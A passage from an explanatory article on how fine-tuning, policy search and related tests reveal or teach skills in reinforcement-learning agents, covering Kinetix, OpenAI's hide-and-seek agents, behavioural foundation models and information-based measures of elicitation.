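For the general agent on Car-Ramp, with $p = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, this is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. An assessor who watched 20 attempts would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing but failures. Rarer skills take far more attempts to find:

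| Success rate | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

Twenty failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only success rates above about 14%. Researchers use the same arithmetic with language models when they check whether any of many sampled answers is correct.

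Reinforcement learning makes so many attempts that even a low success rate gives it many successes to learn from. The team trained on 2,048 copies of a level at once, so if each copy ran for one episode, an agent with a 5% success rate would succeed about 102 times. Training makes the actions that led to those successes more likely, so the agent succeeds more often. An agent that never succeeds on Car-Ramp has no successes to reinforce. The difference between 0% and 5% therefore matters much more for fine-tuning than the difference between 45% and 50%.

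The formula works only if the attempts can differ. In Kinetix, the only source of variation is the agent's random choice among actions. If an assessor made the agent take its most probable action every time, all 20 attempts at Car-Ramp would be identical, and the measured rate would be either 0% or 100%. The success rate can also change during training. A network trained from scratch on Car-Ramp is rewarded for driving forward, so it may become less likely to back up the longer it practises, which would make a success within its billion steps less likely than the formula suggests.

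Matthews and colleagues call Car-Ramp the exception rather than the rule, because fine-tuning succeeded where training from scratch failed on only two of the 74 hand-made levels, Car-Ramp and the hard walker. They also used only one pre-trained agent for Car-Ramp. Another agent, trained the same way with a different random seed, might have started at 20% or at zero. Repeating the fine-tuning can't show this variation, because every run starts from the same agent at 5%.

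The comparison also favors the general agent, which trained for 5 billion steps on other levels before it tried Car-Ramp, while the control trained for 1 billion steps in total. Because the reward is misleading, more training of the same kind might not have helped the control, but a method that explores more widely might have found the jump from scratch.

### Later work

*Parkour in the Wild* (2025) reports a similar result for legged robots. On a type of terrain that none of the team's existing policies could cross, training from scratch found no suitable solution, while a policy already fine-tuned on other terrains learned faster and did better in the end. Its performance on the earlier terrains didn't change significantly.

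The Kinetix team has since tried to produce a general agent with less compute. It trained a separate specialist on each of millions of random levels, then trained one network to imitate the successful ones. According to *3 billion expert transitions across 11 million unique physics-based tasks*, this network outperformed the original paper's from-scratch baseline after the equivalent of less than 24 hours on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning it with rewards then gave strong results with a fraction of the compute needed to train from scratch. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the specialists. Judging by the number of levels and the steps spent on each, the successful ones alone trained for about 21 trillion steps.

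The project also reports that about half of the random levels are solvable. If "solvable" means that a specialist solved the level, the true share is probably higher, because each specialist trained from scratch for at most 10 million steps. Car-Ramp would count as unsolvable by that standard.

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) tried to bring out skills without changing the weights. They trained one network on 209 tasks, 42 of them Kinetix levels, and then showed it examples of expert play on tasks it hadn't trained on. On the Kinetix levels it had trained on, it came close to expert scores from the first episode, even without examples. On new tasks, it reached more than 75% of the expert's score in four of the ten task families, but not in Kinetix.

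Broad training can also make an agent less adaptable. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row and varied the number of tasks in each set. Most of their experiments used a grid world where the agent combines objects. With a moderate number of tasks per set, success at the end of each set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With the most tasks per set, agents started each new set about as well as they had finished the last one, but then barely improved, and they ended at 81%. Their success on the first set still rose from 77% to 93% without further practice on it.

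Kinetix showed the same pattern. Agents trained on 256 random levels at a time kept improving from set to set, while those trained on 65,536 at a time plateaued but forgot less. Seth and colleagues suggest that very varied training favours learning what all the tasks have in common over what is particular to each set. Fine-tuning on a single level may avoid this problem, because the agent only has to adapt to that level.

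A high score before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a high score afterward either. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of choosing training tasks for teams of agents in small StarCraft-style battles. On the easiest of three maps, agents trained with one method started fine-tuning with a high score but finished significantly below agents trained with any of the others.

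## Hide-and-seek: fine-tuning that found little

Fine-tuning greatly raised the XLand agent's scores and made the Kinetix agent reliable at jumping a gap. It helped much less in a 2019 OpenAI experiment, where agents trained to play hide-and-seek had learned to build forts and climb ramps. OpenAI then fine-tuned these agents on five tests of memory and object handling. On three tests the agents did slightly better than networks trained from scratch, but they did no better on the test most like fort-building.

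### Forts, ramps and box surfing

Two teams of one to three agents play in a square arena with walls, ramps and boxes. Agents can push objects and lock them in place. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, a game lasts 240 moves, and the seekers can't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders gain a point while all of them are out of sight and lose one while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents earn no points for touching objects.

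After about 25 million games, the hiders began to barricade themselves in with boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push a ramp up to the barricade and climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers suspected that this was the last new strategy, but after almost 390 million games the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes, which they could move around the arena while standing on them. By 458 million games, the hiders had learned to lock the boxes too.

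Observers understandably credited the agents with a general skill, because the agents kept finding new uses for the same few objects, including one the team hadn't foreseen. Danny Lange of the game company Unity called it an impressive use of a tool and wondered whether such agents might one day invent a ladder. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, was more cautious and asked whether work like this fits agents to one niche or teaches them to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot.

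### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

The team wanted a better measure than watching the agents play. OpenAI's *emergent tool use* explains that the score in a competitive game is a poor guide to progress because it stays flat if both sides improve equally. Ratings like those used in chess can show that an agent beats its earlier versions, but not whether it has learned something new or just got better at what it already did. The distance boxes move is also ambiguous, since an agent can push a box a long way for no purpose.

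The team therefore proposed fine-tuning agents on separate tests, each aimed at one ability, and comparing how fast and how well they learned. One comparison agent was a network trained from scratch. The other had practised a kind of artificial curiosity called count-based exploration, in which an agent earns more for reaching states it has rarely visited. A common formula for the reward is

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

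where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Agents trained in this way moved objects around without any apparent aim, so anyone judging by eye would have ranked the fort-builders far above them.

These are the five tests and the team's description of the results:

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
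|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes slide behind a wall, to the left or right, and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agent |
| Lock and Return | Find and lock one box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in a hidden order, using ramps to get between three rooms without doors | Slightly better than both |
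| Construction From Blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with boxes | Same final score as the fresh network, reached slightly more slowly |

The team published learning curves rather than a table of scores. Most curves average three training runs, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. The Shelter Construction result is the most surprising, because that task most resembles what the agents had done in millions of games.

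Unlike in the XLand experiments, the team replaced the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into actions, with random weights before fine-tuning. Object Counting required a new layer because the agent had to give a prediction instead of moving. But the other four tests used the same actions as the game, so the agent lost part of what it knew about acting before those tests began. Replacing the layer also meant there was no meaningful zero-shot score from which to compute an elicitation gap. The only measure of what the agent had already learned is its lead over the comparison agents.

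### Skills that are hard to pull apart

OpenAI watched the agents build shelters and says they have "the latent skill" to move objects precisely but can't use it in other contexts after a small amount of training. It believes this is because the agents' skills are entangled.

Suppose a hider has learned to push a box into a doorway before the seekers start moving. The same weights might handle the doorway, the seekers and the pushing, so fine-tuning that weakens the response to doorways would also disturb the pushing. If the network instead had a separate mechanism for moving a box to a given place, fine-tuning could connect that mechanism to a new goal with much smaller changes.

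The team also guessed that the hide-and-seek agent did better on some tests by reusing features, such as a good internal record of where things are. They thought that doing better on the other two tests would have required it to reuse whole skills, which is harder. This explains Shelter Construction fairly well but not Object Counting, in which the agent can't move and should need little more than good features.

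Later research showed that networks with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how easy they are to modify. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures by choosing among variants. Others were trained in the ordinary way to produce exactly the same pictures. Changing a certain weight in the Picbreeder skull network smoothly opens the mouth, whereas changing a weight in the trained networks tends to distort the picture incoherently.

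Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, examined what this means for fine-tuning. One of their examples is the function $y = |x|$, which a small network can compute as

$$y = k\,\big[\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)\big], \qquad k = 1.$$

The single weight $k$ sets the slope on both sides of zero. If fine-tuning on positive numbers alone requires a slope of 1.2, the network can raise $k$, which also changes the slope for negative numbers without training on them. A network that has learned the two sides separately can't do this. Lehman and Stanley fine-tuned networks back and forth between such variants using only half of the inputs, then tested them on the other half. The well-organised networks forgot much less than the ordinary ones, although they also failed when the new slope was too far from the old one.

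This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but the networks in these experiments are tiny, and people designed or bred the well-organised ones. OpenAI doesn't report measuring entanglement in the hide-and-seek agents. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents seemed to behave like humans, but that it wasn't clear whether their knowledge was organised like a human's.

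### Skills that were narrow from the start

The agents may never have had a general skill at moving objects. In hide-and-seek, a box is useful where it blocks a line of sight or supports a climb, and nothing in training rewards placing one on an arbitrary mark. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained in mazes were similarly poor at reaching objects that had never been targets.

The best evidence that the agents' skills were narrow comes from fine-tuning copies saved in each phase of the game. Later copies did better on the two navigation tests, Lock and Return and Sequential Lock, which suggests that memory improved over training. On the two construction tests, scores had no clear relation to the phase in which a copy was saved. If learning to build forts had taught the agents something reusable about moving boxes, copies saved after the first forts should have beaten copies saved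 before them.

An entangled skill could produce the same pattern, though, because fine-tuning would have trouble drawing on it at any phase. To distinguish an entangled skill from a narrow one, one could keep the weights fixed and change the game in small steps, for example by using boxes of unfamiliar sizes. An agent whose skill is general but tied to hide-and-seek should cope with many of these changes, because the game still triggers the skill, while an agent with a narrow skill should fail much sooner. The arena's rooms and walls varied at random during training, so the agents had at least learned more than one fixed routine.

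### A method that can miss what is there

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes gains nothing from a skill the agent already has. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) used a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. They started with a policy that could do the last two stages but not the first two. With ordinary fine-tuning, its learning curve was almost indistinguishable from that of a network trained from scratch, because it lost the later skills while learning the earlier ones.

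When trained with an added penalty for departing from its old behaviour in situations from the earlier training, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. The kind of penalty OpenAI used for VPT failed completely here. It applies in whatever situation the agent is in, so it also held the arm to its useless behaviour in the first two stages.

The hide-and-seek agents ran a similar risk. With a random output layer, they would have acted almost at random at first, and early training could have changed the deeper layers before those layers could help. The team reports no protection against this. Training settings had already made a large difference in the game itself. OpenAI found that agents trained on smaller batches of experience (8,000 or 16,000 samples) never reached the stage of locking ramps away in the number of games allowed, while agents trained on larger batches did.

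### Tests that measure something else

Object Counting was meant to test whether the agents have object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. But the test also requires keeping two running totals and reporting them. In hide-and-seek, an agent has at most three opponents to track, and boxes don't slide by themselves. An agent could therefore easily have object permanence and still miscount.

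*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) uses artificial agents to study this problem. Its "Achilles heel" agents have object permanence but are weak in some other respect, and its "fraudsters" behave as if they have object permanence but don't. An assessor who looks only at the overall pass rate may confuse the two.

Shelter Construction also differs from the game more than its name suggests. A hider shelters itself, often using a room's walls, whereas the test requires the agent to enclose a separate object. Sequential Lock requires so many skills at once that even a gain is hard to attribute to one of them. A player who remembers which boxes have failed to lock needs 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 7 attempts on average, while one who picks at random among the boxes still unlocked needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The hide-and-seek agent may have its slight lead because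 it remembers better, or because it uses the ramps faster.

The hide-and-seek tests also left less room for a large gain than XLand, where networks trained from scratch mostly failed. A network trained from scratch could learn Shelter Construction as well as the hide-and-seek agent did, so earlier training could only show up as faster learning.

### How much a small gain tells an assessor

How far a disappointing result should lower an assessor's confidence depends mostly on how often the method misses skills that are there. Let $p$ be the assessor's probability, before the test, that the agent has the skill. Let $m$ be the chance of a small gain if it does, and $q$ the chance of a small gain if it doesn't. After seeing a small gain, the probability that the agent has the skill is

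$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)\,q}.$$

Take $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$. With a method that misses one skill in ten ($m = 0.1$), the probability falls from 50% to 10%. With one that misses six in ten ($m = 0.6$), it falls to 40%. If $m$ is also 0.9, it stays at 50%. On the robot-arm task, ordinary fine-tuning had an $m$ of about 0.9.

The forts are limited evidence in the other direction. They show that the agents can build shelters in unfamiliar rooms when playing hide-and-seek, but not that the agents can move boxes as specified. The construction tests gave little sign of that ability.

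An assessor can estimate $m$ by trying the method on a skill the agent is known to have, as Wołczyk and colleagues did. The hide-and-seek team could have given their agent a random output layer, fine-tuned it on the original game and counted how many games it needed to build forts again. If it had needed nearly as many as an untrained network, the weak results on the five tests would have reflected the limits of the fine-tuning more than those of the agent.

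## Behavioural foundation models: better behaviour already inside the network

Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal it, a problem that behavioural foundation models largely avoid. They train without task rewards, and each ends up with a family of policies in one network. To get the model to do a task, a user chooses one of these policies without changing the weights. In 2025, researchers at Meta and two American universities found that the usual way of choosing often misses better policies in the same family.

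### One network, many policies

The model learns a function $\phi$ that turns each state $s$ into a list of numbers called features, typically 50 to a few hundred of them. Any vector $z$ of the same length then defines a reward,

$$r_z(s) = \phi(s)^\top z,$$

which multiplies each feature by the matching number in $z$ and adds up the results. The policy network takes $z$ as an input alongside the state. During pre-training it meets a great many different vectors, and for each one it learns a policy $\pi_z$ that earns as much of the reward $r_z$ as it can. Most of these models learn from recordings of an agent that simply explored.

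To judge an action, the model estimates the features that $\pi_z$ will go on to collect, with later ones counting for less:

$$\psi(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s, a, \pi_z\Big].$$

This is the successor representation from the simulations of Tolman's maze, with features in place of individual locations. The value of the action is $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$.

When a user brings a new reward $r$, the standard procedure takes a sample of states, looks up the true reward of each, and finds the vector that fits those rewards with the smallest squared error:

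$$z_r = \arg\min_z \mathbb{E}\big[(r(s) - \phi(s)^\top z)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r].$$

This is ordinary linear regression. The agent then runs $\pi_{z_r}$, which is optimal if the features can express the reward exactly and pre-training was perfect, but neither condition usually holds.

Researchers call this procedure zero-shot because it involves no further training. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that it still needs a large set of reward-labelled states. The user therefore supplies far more information about the task than the XLand agent got in its zero-shot tests.

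### A good fit and a bad choice

Regression can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose, for example, that there are three equally common states, and the agent can go to any of them and stay there, earning that state's reward at every step.

| State | Features | True reward | Fitted reward with $z = (0.5, -0.25)$ | Fitted reward with $z = (1, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
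| E | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | −2 |

The regression works out as

$$z_r = \left[\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}5 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}\right]^{-1} \tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ -0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

With this vector, D has the highest fitted reward, so the agent goes to D and earns 0.5 per step. The vector (1, −2), also in the family, ranks A highest, and its policy earns 1 per step.

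The regression fit is much worse for (1, −2) than for $z_r$, with squared errors totalling 4.25 rather than 0.375. Nearly all of that 4.25 comes from E, a state that neither policy would stay in. Regression counts errors in all three states equally, but the agent's behaviour here depends only on which state ranks highest. An assessor who saw a score of 0.5 might conclude that the agent couldn't get to A, although the network contains a policy that does.

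The result also depends on which states are in the sample. If E were only a tenth as common as A and D, regression would give $z_r = (0.8, -1)$. The fitted rewards would be 0.8 for A and 0.6 for D, so the agent would go to A and double its score, with no change to the agent or the task.

### Searching the family

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) asked in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* whether real models contain better policies than the ones regression picks. They tested four models, which differ mainly in how they learn their features. Three, FB, HILP and PSM, controlled simple simulated bodies (a moving point, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot) on 19 tasks in all. The fourth, FB-CPR, was tested on 45 tasks with a humanoid that has 69 controls.

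The team developed two search methods that start from $z_r$ and change only $z$. LoLA picks a starting state, draws several vectors close to the current one, and runs each vector's policy from that same state for up to 250 steps. It then moves $z$ towards the vectors whose policies earned more reward than the others.

ReLA keeps the model's value estimates and trains a small extra network to correct them. The correction accounts for the part of the reward that the regression missed, $r(s) - \phi(s)^\top z_r$. In the example above, that part is +0.5 at A and −0.25 at D, which is enough to rank A highest again.

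Within 20 episodes, LoLA improved on the zero-shot policy by about 10% on the simpler tasks and about 40% on the humanoid. Twenty humanoid episodes are 6,000 steps, whereas the XLand team fine-tuned for 100 million. ReLA and LoLA often found quite different vectors that scored about the same, so the family can contain several good policies for one task.

Since the policy network never changed, every policy the search found was there before it began. These policies must come largely from pre-training, and not just from trying many settings of the network's hundred adjustable inputs. As a control, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, drew 10,000 random vectors for a trained FB model and 10,000 for an untrained network with the same design, and ran the resulting policies. The trained model produced much more varied and successful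 behaviour.

### What happened when every weight could change

Sikchi and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of updating all the zero-shot policy's weights, using TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Performance dropped at first on all the models, and by much more than when only $z$ could change. The humanoid agent lost its skill completely within a few steps and didn't recover quickly. Collecting experience before the first update, which had helped in other researchers' work, didn't prevent this.

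The team attributes the collapse to the size of the problem. The humanoid's policy receives 358 numbers at each step and has millions of weights, while the search over $z$ adjusts at most a few hundred numbers.

Another possible cause is the critic, which guides the updates. TD3 began with an untrained critic, whose early estimates are bound to be poor. But on the humanoid, searching over $z$ steadily improved performance even with a critic trained from scratch. Poor estimates evidently do much less damage when they can only change which policy the agent runs.

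Sikchi and colleagues mention that a penalty for departing from the old policy might help, like the one that kept VPT from losing its skills in Minecraft, but they didn't try one. Full fine-tuning might therefore still work on the humanoid, despite the collapse. But an assessor who tried only the version without a penalty would have found no gain in a network that contained policies that scored 40% higher than its first score.

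Searching over $z$ can also lower performance. On the moving-point tasks, ReLA's scores fell noticeably at first because it moved to a worse policy. Sikchi and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but the policy network was frozen, so it still contained the better policies.

### Where the zero-shot choice goes wrong

To find out why regression gave a poor $z$, the team ran a longer search, of 3 million training steps, with FB, HILP and PSM on the walker, the cheetah and the four-legged robot. They started from a random $z$ and kept the policy network frozen. They varied whether the search used the true reward or the fitted one, $\phi(s)^\top z_r$, and whether it learned from the old recordings or from new practice.

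| Reward used in the search | From recordings | From new practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | Better than zero-shot | Sometimes worse than from recordings |
| True | Better still | Best overall |

Searching with the fitted reward improved performance by around 10–15% with HILP and PSM. This is surprising because, in theory, $\pi_{z_r}$ is already the best policy for that reward. But pre-training has to produce a good policy for every $z$ at once, and it apparently doesn't get all of them right, so a nearby $z$ may have a better policy for the same reward.

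When the agent practised further with the fitted reward, it reached states unlike those in the recordings, and the team suspects the fit was poor there. Practising with the true reward avoids that problem and helped consistently. Errors in the fitted reward and imperfect policies therefore both contributed to the low initial scores.

The zero-shot choice was still a useful place to start. ReLA, starting from $z_r$ and using the model's value estimates, found better policies in 200 episodes than the search from a random vector found in 3 million steps. When the team started LoLA or ReLA from a random vector, scores began lower and caught up much later or not at all.

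### Limits of the search

LoLA compares policies from the same starting point, so it must be able to reset the environment to any earlier state. This is possible in a simulator but generally not with a physical robot. ReLA doesn't need such resets, and on the simpler tasks it reached scores similar to LoLA's after 300 episodes.

Both methods also use the true reward along the paths they try, whereas regression uses it only for the recorded states. Part of the gain therefore comes from new information about the task. Someone who had only the labelled recordings could not have used either method.

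Most of the gains are improvements to behaviour that already worked. An extra 10% on a walking task means the robot walks better, and Sikchi and colleagues report average improvements rather than how many tasks went from failure to success. These results are good evidence that a first score can underestimate an agent's ability, but weaker evidence that an agent can have an ability that its first score doesn't reflect at all.

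In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) tested LoLA without resets or the zero-shot starting point, and LoLA made slow progress. They removed both advantages together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Their own method, OpTI-BFM, uses each reward the agent receives to estimate the right $z$. It tracks which vectors fit the rewards so far and runs the policy that would earn the most if the most favourable of them were correct. Either the policy does well or the new rewards rule out some of those vectors. On 12 tasks, five episodes of this matched regression on 50,000 labelled states. The method therefore finds the zero-shot policy with far less reward data, but this is little evidence that the network contains better policies than that one. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and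 Matignon, 2026) demonstrates a similar idea in a small grid world.

### Better selection without more practice

Several teams have since looked for better vectors using only recorded states. The method in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026), known as ZOL, uses the pre-trained model to estimate how often each policy would visit each recorded state. If $w_z(s)$ is that frequency divided by the state's frequency in the recordings, and $\bar r$ is the average recorded reward, ZOL looks for a vector with a high value of

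$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[w_z(s)\,(r(s) - \bar r)\big],$$

with penalties for moving too far from the starting vector. In the three-state example, $\bar r$ is 0.5. The policy that stays at D gets $J = 0$ and the one that stays at A gets $J = 0.5$, so ZOL would prefer the right one.

Asadulaev and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ring-shaped world where most recorded states lie near the inner edge. They gave an FB model three reward patterns: a square, two circles and a cross. Regression produced blurred versions that mostly reflected where the data was dense. ZOL used the same features and recovered the shapes much more clearly.

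The gains on robot tasks are smaller. On 16 tasks with the simple bodies, ZOL raised FB's average score from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6%. The paper also reports a 10% gain, which is the average of the percentage gains on each task. About a third of that figure comes from a single cheetah task that improved by 52%.

Even the 6% gain may be an overestimate, because Asadulaev and colleagues chose ZOL's settings separately for each task. When they tried 72 combinations of settings across the 16 tasks, the averages they report were all between 593 and 597, barely above FB's original score. Unless those runs differed in some other way, much of the gain seems to depend on adjusting the settings to each task.

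On the humanoid, ZOL improved scores on 31 of 45 tasks, and the average rose by about 3%, based on the paper's task-by-task figures. Most of that gain came from one task, which seems to involve holding one arm high and the other low. Its score rose from 43 to 241, so the network evidently contained a good policy that the usual rule had not selected. But scores fell from 258 to 160 on another arm-raising task, and from 132 to 53 on one of the splits tasks.

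### Getting the order of rewards right

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, concentrate on the error in the three-state example, where the best state didn't get the highest fitted reward. Their method, BLS, divides the sampled states into a high-reward group $G$ and the rest, $N$. It then starts from the regression vector and reduces

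$$L(z) = \log \sum_{s \in G} e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log \sum_{s \in N} e^{\phi(s)^\top z}.$$

The first term grows when a high-reward state gets a low fitted reward, and the second grows when a low-reward state gets a high one. In the example, where $G$ contains only A, $L$ is 0.56 for the regression vector and −0.87 for (1, −2). A further penalty keeps the fitted rewards fairly close to those from the regression.

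BLS uses the same labelled states and frozen network as regression, and takes about a second on one graphics processor. Unlike LoLA and ReLA, it gets no new information about the task, so a higher score can only come from choosing a better policy.

Some of the gains are large. In one experiment, the team trained HILP with different numbers of features and tested it on guiding a four-legged robot through a medium-sized maze:

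| Number of features | Success with regression | Success with BLS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 71% | 85% |
| 50 | 74% | 88% |
| 100 | 59% | 88% |
| 200 | 25% | 82% |
| 500 | 9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 83% |

The network with 500 features contained a policy that got through the maze four times out of five, but an assessor who saw only the regression column would conclude that it could hardly get through at all. This is much closer to finding a hidden ability than a 10% improvement in walking is. The averages cover only three training runs, and with 1,000 features the results varied a lot between runs.

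HILP's success rate on a task with two cubes also rose, from 2.8% to 25.6%. With the other four models, BLS never got above 3.5% on that task. Those models may lack the skill, or BLS may have failed to find it.

On the humanoid, BLS raised the average from 50% to 65% of an expert's score across five separately trained copies of FB-CPR. An existing version of regression that gives extra weight to high-reward states already reached 61%, so part of that gain reflects a poor starting point. Starting from that version, BLS reached 70%.

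Sometimes the best remedy is to state the goal directly. Tu and colleagues asked the humanoid to reach 50 target poses. It succeeded 14% of the time when they turned each pose into a reward and used regression, and 50% of the time when they used the vector the model assigns to the target pose. Only the description of the goal had changed, as in XLand's goal-switching test. Refining that vector with BLS added less than 2 percentage points.

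### When the search finds nothing

Tu and colleagues also ran the earlier methods on nine groups of navigation and manipulation tasks where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Averaged over five models, regression succeeded 28.7% of the time, LoLA 27.7%, ReLA 20.8% and BLS 35.1%. ZOL works only with FB, where it succeeded 40.2% of the time, compared with 40.8% for regression.

Asadulaev and colleagues compared the methods on similar tasks and also got poor results for LoLA and ReLA, which scored 42% and 39%, while plain FB scored 45%. Their comparison is more favourable to their own method, which scored 47%. LoLA and ReLA probably struggle on these tasks because an agent that seldom reaches the goal learns little about which vectors are better. An assessor who had tried only those two methods would have found no sign of the better policies that BLS brought out.

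### What no choice of z can bring out

Useful behaviour can be in the network well before regression can select it. Bendib and colleagues saved copies of an FB model during pre-training and searched each one for many different, successful behaviours. On the two tasks they tested, the search score rose sharply in the first 40,000 training steps and soon levelled off, while the zero-shot score kept climbing. They conclude that pre-training produces varied behaviour early and takes longer to learn which vector goes with which reward. A rising zero-shot score may therefore partly reflect better selection rather than new skills. But the search score is a total over many behaviours, so a high score doesn't mean that the early copies already had the best policy for each task.

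No search, however good, can find behaviour outside the family, as Bendib and colleagues note. For example, some objectives are best met by acting partly at random. According to *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026), standard training may produce only policies that always act the same way in the same state, in which case no $z$ selects a suitable policy.

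These models are also general in a narrower sense than the XLand agent, since they usually learn many tasks with one body in one environment. When Grigsby and colleagues trained standard models on several versions of a grid world, the agents stopped adapting to new rewards because they had no information about which version they were in. Similarly, a humanoid trained under varying wind and gravity copied recorded movements less accurately in familiar conditions than one trained without the variation. Its average joint error was 133, compared with 117. Training it with an extra network that estimates the current conditions cut the error to about 122.

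## Did fine-tuning reveal the skill or teach it?

Searching a behavioural foundation model leaves its policy network unchanged, but many of the other experiments changed the agent's weights. In those experiments, a higher score could come from an old skill, a new one or both.

Five tests help to distinguish a skill that fine-tuning revealed from one it taught. Researchers can train a fresh network on the same task, measure how much information the training supplied, try to elicit the skill without changing the weights, look for successes among many samples taken before training, or check for gains on tasks left out of the training. All five can mislead. To find out how badly, researchers have built language models with a deliberately hidden skill, so they can compare each test's result with what the model is known to contain.

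### What a fresh network can't settle

A from-scratch control shows whether an agent's earlier training helped with the new task. It doesn't show whether the help came from the skill in question or from something more general. Three invented networks illustrate the problem:

| Invented network | First score | After 10 demonstrations | After 100,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skill but doesn't use it | 5% | 88% | 90% |
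| Lacks the skill but learns fast | 5% | 9% | 90% |
| Fresh | 0% | 0% | 12% |

If an assessor looks only at the first and last scores, the two trained networks seem identical, and both are far ahead of the fresh one. The XLand agent could be like either trained network.

If the agent only matches the fresh network, that doesn't settle the question either. With ordinary fine-tuning, the simulated robot arm in the hide-and-seek section gained almost nothing from the skills it already had.

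### Measuring what the training supplied

The middle column of the table suggests a better test, which is to see how little help is enough. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement for language models. The model sees training examples one at a time. If it gives the correct answer a probability $p$ before training on it, that answer costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a surprising answer costs more. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost above what the finished model would have paid:

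$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big].$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ just before it trains on that pair, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions.

Suppose two models start at 8 bits per answer and end at 1. One drops to 2 bits after the first example and to 1 after the second, so its EDL is 7 + 1 = 8 bits. The other improves evenly over 1,000 examples, and its EDL is about 3,500 bits. Both models have the same first and last scores, but the second needed over 400 times as much information. If the training answers are random, the EDL is close to zero however long training lasts, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

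One demonstration can be enough if the network already has the skill and only has to select it. If 1,000 skills are equally likely and the demonstration fits only one, it supplies $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits, which is enough to identify that skill. Teaching a new skill with many parts takes more examples. If there are 100 parts and each example shows one at random, a learner needs about 519 examples on average to see them all.

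Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily when training brings out an existing skill, and to rise for a while when training teaches a new one. They also describe an experiment in which they decided in advance which models would have the skill, a control the XLand experiment lacked. Teaching a model the underlying skill first, such as multiplication written with an operator, cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of language models and finds that bringing out a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level.

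Limiting how many weights training can change also restricts what it can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred weights can't store much of a new skill, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The search over $z$ in behavioural foundation models similarly leaves little room to teach a new skill.

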